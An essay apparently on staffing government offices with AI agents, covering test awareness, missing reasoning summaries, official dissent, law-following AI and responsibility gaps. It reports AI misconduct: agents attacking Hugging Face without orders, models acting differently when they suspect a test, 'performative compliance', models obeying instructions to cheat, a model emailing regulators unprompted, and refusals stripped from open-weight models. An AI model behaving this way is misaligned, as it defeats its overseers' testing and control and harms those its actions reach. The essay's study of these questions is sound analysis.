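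A model may mention that it could be in a test without changing its behaviour. In AISI's hacking tasks, Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated, sometimes by pointing out real mistakes in the simulation. AISI doesn't yet know how far this affected what the model did. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the results would be weaker evidence of real-world danger. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

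Human officials also behave differently when they know someone is judging them, as the schedulers in Phoenix did. Inspectors can avoid this problem by examining old files, since the official who decided a case two years ago didn't know anyone would pick it for review.

The same approach should work better for testing an AI office than a scenario about an invented company or an imaginary hacking target. Testers can take real files, change one line in each and send them to the agent through the ordinary channels, mixed in with that day's claims. They would have to stop any resulting decisions from taking effect. The agent would have few clues to distinguish the test files from the others, though testers would need to check this, for instance by asking another copy of the model to guess which files were tests.

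### What the director can see

AI staff could considerably reduce the problem of hidden work, which is separate from the problem of hidden reasons. Rozenshtein, a former US Department of Justice lawyer, describes the federal bureaucracy as very hard to govern because its decisions are decentralized and its information is scattered. He expects AI to give presidents much closer control over it.

An AI-staffed benefits office can store every file an agent opened, every instruction it received and every letter it sent. The director could ask how many people lost their payments while they were in hospital and get an answer the same day. In Phoenix, an inspector had to investigate to find out how long veterans were really waiting for care.

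But an organisation can have records without knowing what is in them. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but was slow to connect them with the attack. The people who need the records may also receive only some of them. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that AISI did not consistently receive summaries of Astra's reasoning through the connection that customers use. Up to 80% were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A ministry using the same connection would still know what its agents had decided, but would often lack even a summary of why.

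Decisions could be harder to trace if the AI supplier's engineers see the full reasoning while the director sees only summaries. A ministry could require fuller records in its contract and keep its own copy of the model version it uses, so that inspectors could re-run a disputed case later. Without that copy, a supplier's routine update could make it impossible to repeat last year's decisions.

### Opaque systems in secret offices

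None of these methods helps people if the government denies them access. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI in national security a "double black box." As Rozenshtein explains it, the inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even the officials in charge may be unable to explain. The outer box is official secrecy. The government classifies the details of operations and can invoke state secrets to stop a court from examining them. Congress can still withhold money and demand briefings, but it depends on the executive for the information it needs to decide when to do so.

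A committee that learned nothing about a secret programme in 1970 was no better off because humans ran it. But AI staff can make oversight harder once a committee gets past the secrecy. If people run the programme, the committee can question them under oath and compare their accounts. If AI systems staff it, the committee may find officials who don't know why the system chose a target, and written reasoning that may not contain the answer.

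The committee could learn a good deal by re-running the decision, but it would need the model, the instructions and the original data, all of which the executive controls. Legislators could make access a condition of funding and have inspectors with security clearance run the tests. Ordinary offices can create a similar barrier by treating a supplier's model as a trade secret. A ministry can avoid this by refusing to buy models that appeal bodies can't test.

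Access would help less in national security than in a benefits office, which has thousands of closed cases that testers can alter and run again. Testers of a system meant to respond to an attack on the power grid may have hardly any real cases to use. They would have to invent nearly all their test cases, which makes it more likely that the model could detect the test.

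## Do AI staff lack internal dissent, and does it matter?

Testing can show how an AI agent will respond to an order, and it may show that the agent will obey. Human officials sometimes disobey. Internal dissent is refusal, delay, formal objection, resignation or disclosure by an organization's own staff, as when the caseworker refused to stop a claimant's payment. If AI agents do none of these things, the people in charge will control them more tightly than anyone has controlled human officials. Some legal scholars think this tighter control is one of the main dangers of AI in government.

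### How officials dissent

Each form of dissent works in its own way:

- *Refusal.* An official declines to carry out an order, so her superior has to find someone else and perhaps explain why.
- *Delay.* She carries out the order slowly or reads it narrowly, hoping that her superior will forget it, change his mind or leave office.
- *Formal objection.* She puts her disagreement in writing, which leaves a record that her superior knew about the problem.
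- *Resignation.* She leaves, which costs the organization her skills and may embarrass it if she says why.
- *Disclosure.* She tells an inspector, a legislator or a journalist, who may be able to stop what she can't.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that people who are unhappy with an organization can either leave it (exit) or complain from inside (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and readier to complain, but leaders listen more when they fear that the complainer might go. Hirschman noted how rarely American officials resigned in protest over the Vietnam War. The doubters stayed, and their colleagues came to treat them as official critics. President Lyndon Johnson would greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everybody knew what the critic would say, so he was easy to ignore. An AI agent's objections would also be easy to ignore,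 because it can't threaten to quit.

Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, studied less visible methods in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). She uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials who work against their superiors' wishes, usually without telling them. They leak documents, hold back information or help outside groups put pressure on their own agency. Jennifer Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) discusses when ideas about civil disobedience can justify officials in openly defying their superiors. A minister can respond to open defiance by defending the order, changing it or replacing the official, but she may never find out about covert resistance.

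The legal scholar Neal Katyal wanted the law to encourage disagreement inside the government. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he argued that Congress had become a weak check on the president, so the executive branch needed checks of its own. He proposed that agencies have overlapping responsibilities and review one another's plans, with an impartial official to settle disputes between them. He also proposed strong protection for civil servants and reports to Congress.

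### How often do officials speak up?

In 1980 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed them about wrongdoing. About 45% said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and some 70% of those had not reported it. In the board's 2010 survey, only about 11% had seen wrongdoing, but roughly a third of employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. In an Australian survey of more than 7,600 public servants, published in 2008, a smaller share of those who had reported wrongdoing, about 22%, said managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it.

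These figures rely on officials' own judgments about what counts as wrongdoing or reprisal. They suggest that dissent is fairly common but risky, and that many witnesses stay silent. A single report can expose a problem, as Samuel Foote's complaint did with the waiting lists in Phoenix, but the early warnings about Robodebt achieved nothing.

### The democratic case against dissent

Dissent can make an office less responsive to its principals and more responsive to moral reasons they have overlooked or don't care about. If the office is supposed to track its principals' reasons, such dissent reduces control unless the law supports the dissenting official.

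In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith objects on democratic grounds that voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. If AI agents obeyed both the president and the law, he doesn't see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship. Rozenshtein replies that a balance between the president, Congress and permanent officials may reflect what the public wants better than the president alone does. He also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of the other party.

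Dissenting officials do not necessarily have better values than their government. In the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, many senior officials had served the monarchy and disliked the republic. Bondeli's *Noblesse Aveugle* uses county records from 1917 to 1932 to show that traditional administrative elites undermined democracy in Prussia, the largest German state. In *Cursed Inheritance*, Bondeli reports that replacing an autocratic law enforcement official reduced the Nazi vote by two percentage points on average and raised the combined vote of pro-democratic parties by more than three. Counties where this happened also had less deadly political violence. Stricter control from above would have helped the republic survive.

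### When officials comply

Many of the same administrations later served the Nazis efficiently. *The Cost of State-Building* (Heldring 2025) uses their record to test two views of strong bureaucracies. The optimistic view, which goes back to Weber, is that impartial officials resist abuse and delay carrying out illegal orders. The cautionary view is that a government can use an effective administration for any purpose, including repression.

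The secret police put German Jews on the trains, but local officials helped by tracking where Jewish residents lived, listing people to deport and organizing transport to the station. Heldring compared municipalities within 50 kilometres of either side of Prussia's former borders. The formerly Prussian ones, which had inherited a stronger local bureaucracy, deported 36% more Jews than the others after he adjusted for the size of the Jewish population in 1939. He also collected data on 425 train transports and found that deportations were more effective at stops in formerly Prussian areas than at other stops on the same train's route.

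Stronger local hatred of Jews doesn't seem to explain this. Heldring examined 744 antisemitic incidents from before 1933, when party thugs acted without the help of local government, and found no difference between the two groups. The formerly Prussian municipalities were also better at building roads, collecting rubbish and raising taxes, before and after the Nazis took power. Apparently the officials applied the same competence to whatever the government wanted.

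The study is a working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it measures deportations, so it doesn't show how many officials objected. The regime had also made the deportations legal within Germany, and Heldring leaves open whether officials would have behaved differently had they been illegal. But if capable and rule-bound officials usually resisted abuse, we would expect the best administrations to have deported fewer people. When the Nazis took over the Prussian protective police, supposedly a very republican service, they saw a need to dismiss only 1.7% of its enlisted men.

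### Staff with nothing to lose

Heldring's evidence suggests that human dissent is a weak safeguard, but AI staff might not dissent at all. In their 2026 essay on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons American officials sometimes resist a president. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, prosecutors under a later president might charge them with crimes, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to think AI systems would have any of these incentives by default. They expect developers to optimize the systems for obedience instead.

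Human staff can also expose wrongdoing, as insiders did with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers will necessarily build government AI to protect secrets, so it will not expose scandals unless someone designs it to. Officials who realize this may give their most controversial work to AI systems. Automating a small part of a government could therefore remove much of the protection whistleblowers provide, if they would have been most useful in that part.

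*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their principals and indifferent to the law. A henchman obeys the law mainly to keep its principal out of trouble, so it breaks the law whenever the principal's expected gain is greater than their expected loss. It might even hide the violation from the principal so that they can truthfully deny knowing about it.

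One hypothetical illustrates the danger. To make an example of a prisoner who was rude to a guard, a prison warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, and he loses his sight. He could sue a human warden for damages, but not an AI agent, because it isn't a person under the statute. The state has immunity, and the medical staff aren't liable because the note deceived them. The forgery also prevents dissent, because the pharmacist, who might have refused to blind a man, believes the note is real.

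### A president in every office

Rozenshtein argues that AI could carry a president's preferences into decisions that no president has time to consider. Developers would train a model, which he calls a cognitive proxy, on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to check every memo or decision against it, and the White House would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct it. A president who has never thought about permits for building on wetlands would in effect have an opinion on each one. Officials now slow down directives, misread guidance or don't know what the president wants, and the proxy would leave much less room for any of that.

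AI could also make dissent riskier for the human staff who remain. Rozenshtein reports that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by Donald Trump, used an AI model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about their future. He acknowledges elsewhere that press reports don't make clear how far such efforts got. But a government could use the same technique to search every message on its systems for signs of disloyalty.

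A bureaucracy like this would meet the tracking condition better than any before it, at least if the president is the relevant principal. But the commander who launched an unlawful attack also had meaningful human control of her weapon. Requiring AI staff to respond more closely to the head of the bureaucracy would therefore worsen the problem that worries Rozenshtein.

Goldsmith doubts that a proxy would work so well. In September 2025, the US struck an alleged drug-smuggling boat from Venezuela, and a second strike followed. Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike, and Goldsmith wonders how any model could have predicted that. Rozenshtein answers that a proxy only has to reflect the president's wishes better than existing staff do, and that it would matter most in remote offices that get little attention from political appointees. Goldsmith also asks what would happen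 to deliberation, since officials from different agencies bring up facts that the president didn't know. If so, a president who eliminates disagreement may also lose information that would have changed his mind.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) disagrees with Rozenshtein. He thinks a president gains more power from a single model in the Oval Office that brings information up from the agencies than from many copies that push his opinions down to them. He imagines John F. Kennedy consulting such a model during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his advisers. The model might consist of several specialized agents, including one that criticizes the president's plans.

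This would change how dissent is voiced more than whether orders are refused. A critical agent might tell the president things that ambitious advisers wouldn't. But DiNapoli warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber at the top of the government. He also worries that a president might abandon his own responsibilities by deferring too much to the model. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 38% of senior executives said they would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf. If a president did the same, the agencies might perfectly follow instructions that reflected no human's judgment.

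### The freedom not to act

Officials and soldiers can also show restraint without disobeying anyone. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might follow the laws of war better than soldiers. They still want a human who can intervene during an attack, because the law permits soldiers to shoot enemy combatants but doesn't oblige them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, and a weapon built to use all the force the law allows would have done so.

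Shany and Shereshevsky care more about the possibility of choosing than about compassion. They think people keep some dignity in war because the outcome is never completely fixed, even if only a whim saves them. They accept that this argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. Engineers might also build weapons that sometimes hold fire, although Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that governments plan to build them.

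Civilian law depends on restraint too. Rozenshtein points out that Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors and agencies would ignore most trivial violations. An AI system that detected and punished every violation would follow the statute's wording but be harsher than Congress intended. Here, officials' restraint helps an agency track the legislature's reasons.

Whim is much less attractive in an office that decides thousands of claims. Orwell was free to spare his enemy, and a similar freedom makes the outcome of an asylum claim depend on which judge hears it. A legislature could write some mercy into the rules, for instance by forbidding penalties for small overpayments, and AI staff would then apply it to everybody. But the legislature couldn't write a rule for every case like that of the man with the trousers.

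### Do current models refuse?

AI developers don't aim for perfect obedience. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model to the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed. It wants Claude to refuse to help with one, even if Anthropic gives the order. But for now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it doesn't yet trust the model's judgment. OpenAI's published rules similarly tell its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. The claim that AI staff wouldn't disclose abuses therefore fits developers' stated intentions better than the claim that they would obey every order.

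Stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct either another person or a language model to report the results of die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models were far more likely to comply than the human agents. An explicit prohibition made the models cheat less but usually didn't stop them completely. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, and inflating a die roll is very different from cutting off somebody's income.

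Models have also reported wrongdoing without being asked to. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave the model access to email and told it to act boldly. The model found evidence of falsified drug trials at an invented company and wrote to US regulators. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) reports that how often models did this varied widely between model families. They did it more often when the instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or came with a detailed workflow. The effect of detailed workflows is discouraging for a benefits office, where nearly all work comes with one.

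In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which no human had ordered, the investigators found no agent that alerted a human. None of this evidence comes from giving models the kind of order a minister might give an official. But it does show that models' readiness to refuse or disclose depends on their training and instructions, so whoever controls those can largely decide how much dissent there is.

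### Whose rules should an agent refuse to break?

To prevent AI henchmen, O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", agents that would be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. The agents themselves would have legal duties, including those in core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Governments could not use agents in certain sensitive roles unless the agents had been shown to meet this standard, much as the law already keeps some lawbreakers out of government jobs. Earlier proposals assumed that engineers would have to translate each rule into code. Current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues think agents could now be made to follow a much wider set of laws.

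AI agents probably won't obey the law by default. Existing training methods offer no strong guarantee that an agent will do what its principal intends, so it might break the law even if its principal wants it to obey. If the methods did work, an agent would break the law whenever its principal wanted it to.

One objection to letting AI staff refuse orders is that their refusals follow the developer's values. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, though it would draw couples of other races. Critics blamed the politics of Silicon Valley. O'Keefe and colleagues share some of this concern and cite research that finds models' stated political views closest to the centre left. This is one reason they prefer the law as the limit on obedience. Unlike a company's ethics, the law has democratic authority over a president.

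The law doesn't remove the developer's influence, though, because somebody has to interpret it. If the agent follows the opinions of the government's lawyers, a president can appoint lawyers who approve what he wants. O'Keefe and colleagues ask in the 2026 essay whether biased legal opinions could allow harmful uses of AI. If the agent relies on its own reading instead, that reading comes from training that a private company designed. Human officials face the same choice, but their readings of the law don't all come from one source.

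Law-following agents would also carry out any wrong that is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and note that the law may even require some immoral acts. The Nazis took great trouble to legalize persecution before carrying it out, so an agent that followed their statutes might have prepared the lists as efficiently as any Prussian clerk. Only an agent that gave more weight to constitutional principles, or to morality, would have refused.

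In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that training can make legal compliance last. She warns of "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law while being tested and breaks it once oversight weakens. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes ideas that more than forty scholars discussed in August 2025, but does not present them as a consensus.

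A government can also get rid of AI refusals it dislikes, much faster than it could replace a workforce of reluctant officials. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. If a developer has published a model's weights, users can remove refusals without changing supplier. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusals in 13 such models by removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity.

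### One refusal in 300

The number of staff who decide separately also matters. Suppose that an abusive order goes to 300 officials, and each refuses with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one refusal is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Suppose 300 officials each have a 1% chance of refusing an order and decide independently. On average three will refuse, and there will almost always be a few who do. If 300 copies of one AI model have the same 1% chance of refusing but all decide alike, the average is still three, but either all 300 will refuse or none will.

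Human refusals aren't independent either. Officials read the same legal advice, fear the same superiors and watch what their colleagues do. Heldring found the effect of Prussian administration concentrated in municipalities with more hierarchy, a stronger bureaucratic culture and more zealous superiors. Suppose, then, that the 300 officials work in ten offices of 30, and that everyone follows the head of the office, who refuses with probability 1%:

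| Staff | Chance of at least one refusal | Chance of 30 or more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 independent officials | 95% | Almost zero |
| Ten offices of 30 that follow their heads | About 10% | About 10% |
| 300 identical AI copies | 1% | 1% |

The first column matters most for disclosure, since one person can expose a secret programme. The second matters more for stopping a large operation. If the order is to cut off 300 claimants, one official's refusal protects one claimant, and only until the director reassigns the file. Identical copies are bad at raising an alarm, but if they do refuse, they all refuse and the order is not carried out. Suppose their developer trained them to refuse a plainly unlawful order with 99% probability. They would be a far stronger barrier than 300 officials who were each equally likely to refuse or comply, because about 150 of those officials would carry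 out the order.

Copies of a model can decide differently, because their answers can vary at random and they handle different files. If each copy refused at random 1% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal would again be 95%. But the director could resubmit the file, and another copy would probably comply without knowing about the first refusal. A human colleague who took over the file might hear why it was reassigned.

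Schmitz and Bryson argue that more capable technology can't replace the variety of moral outlooks among officials. Buying several models would restore only a little of that variety. If three models each independently had a 1% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 3%, up from 1% with a single model.

Seeing a colleague refuse can also make people more willing to refuse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. In one standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers reached that level. A visible refusal can therefore have a much larger effect than the calculation suggests.

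An AI-staffed office could automatically send each refusal, along with the order that caused it, to an inspector or a legislative committee. The director could then no longer hide a refusal by resubmitting the file. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to alert Congress in this way. A president might veto such a requirement or classify the reports. But the democratic objection to dissent would be weaker against such reports than against an official's leaks, because elected legislators would have decided in advance which orders they wanted to hear about.

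## Is a stricter standard for AI-staffed organizations a double standard?

A law that made AI staff report every refusal to a legislative committee would ask for something that legislators rarely ask of human offices. Supporters of AI staffing could call it a double standard, which means treating two cases differently when they don't differ in any relevant way. Whether they are right depends partly on what the law demands. Suppose the legislature accepts that the disability benefits office, with human staff, gets up to 8% of its decisions wrong. It could be stricter with an AI-staffed office in any of these ways:

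| Demand | What the AI-staffed office must do |
|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Get no more than 2% of decisions wrong |
| Same threshold by other means | Get no more than 8% wrong, but also limit its pace and report refusals |
| Stricter proof | Get no more than 8% wrong, and show this on thousands of test files before it opens |

Only the higher threshold requires the AI office to be better than the human one. Anyone who defends that threshold has to show that the same mistakes are worse, or easier to avoid, when AI staff make them.

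Requiring AI-staffed organizations to meet the same standard by different means is easier to defend. A lorry needs stronger brakes than a bicycle to stop in the same distance, and requiring them isn't a double standard. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues for a change of means even in war. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a threat is connected with a white van, and then see one. They have to rely on cues such as its timing and movements. He argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, a stressed soldier's veto is a poor safeguard. He wants commanders to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. A minister could similarly decide in advance how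 many ineligible claims to pay to avoid refusing genuine ones. But reviewing individual cases makes more sense in an office than in combat, because the reviewer has time to check a claim by telephoning the hospital.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that people have not usually insisted on human control when they delegate to machines. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot is supposed to keep her hands off the stick, because the computer sets the angle more safely than she would. This is a good argument against requiring direct control everywhere, but it doesn't show that people have done without control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, since the computer does what the pilot and its designers want, and she monitors the launch.

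Stricter proof is often reasonable for something new. Drug regulators require trials of new medicines that aspirin never had to pass before it went on sale. But a strict test with too few cases can in effect require a lower error rate. Suppose the AI office's true error rate is 7%, and the legislature wants a test that an office with an 8% error rate would pass no more than one time in 20. With 400 test files, the AI office can make at most 22 mistakes and still pass. It will make 28 on average, so it has only about a one in seven chance of passing. With 10,000 files, it will almost certainly pass. Legislators who demand strict proof should therefore make sure the office can be tested on enough files.

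### Does a failed baseline refute the standard?

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for anyone charged with a serious crime who can't afford one. Florida had generally done this only when the defendant faced the death penalty, but its failure to meet the standard was not a reason to reject it. Clarence Gideon had gone to prison after representing himself at trial, and when he had a lawyer at a second trial, the jury acquitted him.

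The demandingness objection has a gap. Even if human bureaucracies have always failed, and AI-staffed ones don't differ from them in any relevant way, it follows only that both deserve the same standard. A government could treat them equally by demanding less of AI staff or more of human officials. The objection succeeds only if the human baseline was good enough, and the people who investigated Robodebt and the waiting lists in Phoenix clearly didn't think it was.

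A defender can make a better argument from the standard's link to moral responsibility. If every bureaucracy in history fails the standard, no minister has been responsible for a ministry's actions in the way the account describes. That is hard to believe, so the standard must be too strict. This resembles Horowitz and Scharre's argument that a usable concept has to fit the ways people have actually used weapons. The defender's argument is convincing against a very high threshold, but many human offices would pass a lower one, so the implausible conclusion would no longer follow.

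### Ought implies can

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can," meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If human bureaucracies couldn't have met the standard, it would be unfair to blame them for failing.

Many human offices could have done better, though. Some American asylum offices were far more consistent than others that applied the same law. AI offices may also be able to do things that human offices can't, such as deciding an old case again from scratch.

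The principle also leaves open what people should do when they can't meet a standard. A surgeon who can't operate safely has no duty to do so, but she still has a duty not to operate if the patient can safely wait for someone better. For most of history, governments had no alternative to human officials, and closing the benefits office would have stopped every payment. A government considering AI staff can usually keep its existing office instead, so it can reasonably demand more of the replacement before it switches, as it might with a private contractor.

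However, waiting for AI to meet the stricter standard can harm people. Suppose the human office makes 300,000 decisions a year and gets 8% wrong, the AI office would get 4% wrong, and the standard allows 2%. If the government rejects the AI office for failing the standard, 12,000 more people a year receive a wrong decision. They have a strong complaint against anyone who rejected the more accurate office on principle.

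A defender of the stricter standard can answer that averages hide rare disasters. If a shared fault made all 300,000 decisions wrong in one year out of 24, it would cancel the gains from the other 23. But if monitoring stopped the fault within two weeks, only about 11,500 decisions would be wrong, slightly less than the gain from one ordinary year. In this example, it is better to require monitoring and let the office open.

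An accurate office can still be hard to control. It might make few mistakes under today's rules but adapt badly when the legislature changes them. A legislature could reasonably accept some extra mistakes to keep an office it can redirect, but it should say how many.

### The idealized soldier

*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) makes a detailed case for treating people and machines alike. Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who perceives accurately, thinks rationally, isn't swayed by anger or fear, and reliably does what he has decided to do, and uses decades of psychological research to argue that this soldier doesn't exist. In one study, naval air-defense officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and neglected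 how likely a threat was to begin with. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. Another study found that angry American soldiers were more likely to kick and hit civilians. Attempts to train such biases away have had little success.

According to Heller, putting a person in charge of an autonomous weapon brings these weaknesses back and adds new ones. Operators may trust a machine too much or too little. Scholars have blamed too little trust for the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* ignored data showing that the plane was climbing. Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the fighting starts, when they have the time to think that soldiers in combat usually lack, people would choose a lawful target or type of target and check that the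 weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers.

The kind of control Heller rejects requires a human to understand the whole situation, have time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require this. On their account, the weapon could track the reasons of the people who certify it, and responsibility for what it does could be traced to them. Certification is therefore better understood as another way to achieve control than as a replacement for it.

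His complaint about idealized humans also applies to offices. Anyone who defends human staff by describing a conscientious caseworker who notices every illness and refuses every unlawful order has to account for the wide differences between immigration judges and for the German officials who helped organize deportations. But caseworkers have better conditions than soldiers, since they can take their time and ask a colleague, and claimants can appeal. Evidence about people in combat therefore probably makes officials look worse than they are.

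Heller may idealize the machines in turn. He describes autonomous weapons as tools that simply carry out the targeting rules people have given them, and he thinks programmers might be able to make them refuse any order to attack a target they identify as civilian. This description fits older software better than today's AI agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face when nobody had told them to. He may be right that weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but a ministry has to judge the agents it can use now.

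### Do human organizations have the same responsibility gaps?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by machines that learn as they operate. The makers can't predict or control exactly what these machines will do, so blaming the makers seems unfair, but blaming the machine makes no sense. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign to people and how much we strongly feel somebody should bear. Philosophers have claimed to find such gaps in governments and corporations as well as in new technologies.

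The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* suggests how Thompson's problem of many hands can leave an accountability gap. When an institution does something appalling, the individuals' combined responsibility may fall short of the wrong. Heller argues that accountability gaps count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps with human soldiers. For example, a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistook it for an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if he was very careless.

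Other writers doubt that AI creates a new problem. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how we should assign responsibility. Köhler later suggested basing human responsibility on the use of certain agents as instruments. On that view, a director who uses AI caseworkers as instruments could answer for what they do. Peter Königs accepts that gaps in responsibility may arise, but only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he thinks we needn't worry much about them.

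Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs's position is incoherent because a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity by definition bothers someone. Champagne also argues that we have to accept that some people will be born sociopaths, but nobody has to build an autonomous robot.

The argument from definitions achieves little because it doesn't establish how bad a gap is or whether human organizations have larger ones. Champagne also restricts it to robots that are autonomous in a strict sense, close to having free will, so that no human decision causes what they do. AI agents in a benefits office don't meet that condition, because their behaviour depends on how people train and instruct them, and the director can be at fault for failing to test them. Avoidability is a better reason for caution, since someone chooses to introduce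 AI staff and can be responsible for that choice.

Even so, an AI office might do less harm than a human one but more harm that nobody can be blamed for. Suppose the human office makes 24,000 wrong decisions a year, and nobody is at fault for 6,000 of them. The AI office makes 12,000, but nobody is at fault for 9,000. If responsibility matters because blame deters carelessness, the AI office looks better, since it makes fewer wrong decisions overall and fewer through carelessness. If claimants are owed an answer from someone who did wrong, the human office has an advantage.

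Before the AI office opens, a government could reduce the conflict by requiring a named official to accept responsibility for the office's mistakes. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed something similar for robots. The official would then have a reason to insist on good tests, and claimants would know whom to hold responsible. But this works only if the official can delay the opening, because otherwise the ministry has just chosen someone to blame.

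### New offices and old ones

Apart from speed, opacity and obedience, AI-staffed offices also differ from most human ones because they are new. Building codes often require more of new buildings than of old ones, because it is much cheaper to include a fire exit in the plans than to add one to a finished building. Similarly, a ministry can specify complete records and a clear route for appeals when it orders an AI system. To get the same from an old department, it may have to change habits and computer systems that thousands of people rely on.

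This is a good reason to require safeguards that are easy to build in. But rules that apply only to newcomers can protect bad incumbents. The US Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new power stations than for existing ones, and economists have argued that this encouraged owners to keep old, dirty plants running. A minister might similarly keep a poor human office to avoid the stricter rules for AI. To prevent this, a government could gradually extend the easier safeguards to human offices, as Australia did when it required cabinet proposals to disclose legal advice, whether people or machines would carry them out.

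Replacing human staff may also be hard to undo. A ministry that replaced 500 caseworkers with AI could need years to train new ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect skills to decline even before machines take over, because people who think AI will do a job have less reason to learn it. Human bureaucracies are hard to remove too, and Weber thought they were among the hardest social structures to destroy. But when new officials replace old ones, there are still people who know how to do the work.

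Going back to human caseworkers would be hard, which is a reason to want more proof before the last ones leave. It is a weaker reason for a higher threshold, because a ministry can make the change easier to reverse, for example by running both systems side by side for a year and keeping 50 trained officials afterwards. If the ministry refuses to pay for this, a higher threshold becomes easier to justify, since any fault the tests missed could last much longer.

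### States that need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about what happens when AI replaces people across a whole society. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Even rulers who care only about power therefore have reasons to educate the population and keep it fairly content. A dictator still needs human security forces, which can refuse orders or let someone else overthrow him.

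If AI did this work and generated most of the tax revenue, these reasons would weaken. Elections might continue, but politicians could lose much of their practical need to please voters. Even if each AI system followed its instructions, the state as a whole could drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

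The comparison gives their argument some support, but the evidence about oil is disputed. In a study of many countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) found that relying on natural resources didn't generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Perhaps institutions that are already strong can survive when a government comes to depend less on its people. That would be a reason to build controls before AI staff arrive.

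A government can also depend on its officials without depending on the public, so it can pay officials and soldiers well and neglect everyone else. In Nazi Germany, the state's dependence on local administrators did little to protect Jewish residents. Human staffing is therefore an unreliable safeguard, though removing it everywhere at once could still be dangerous.

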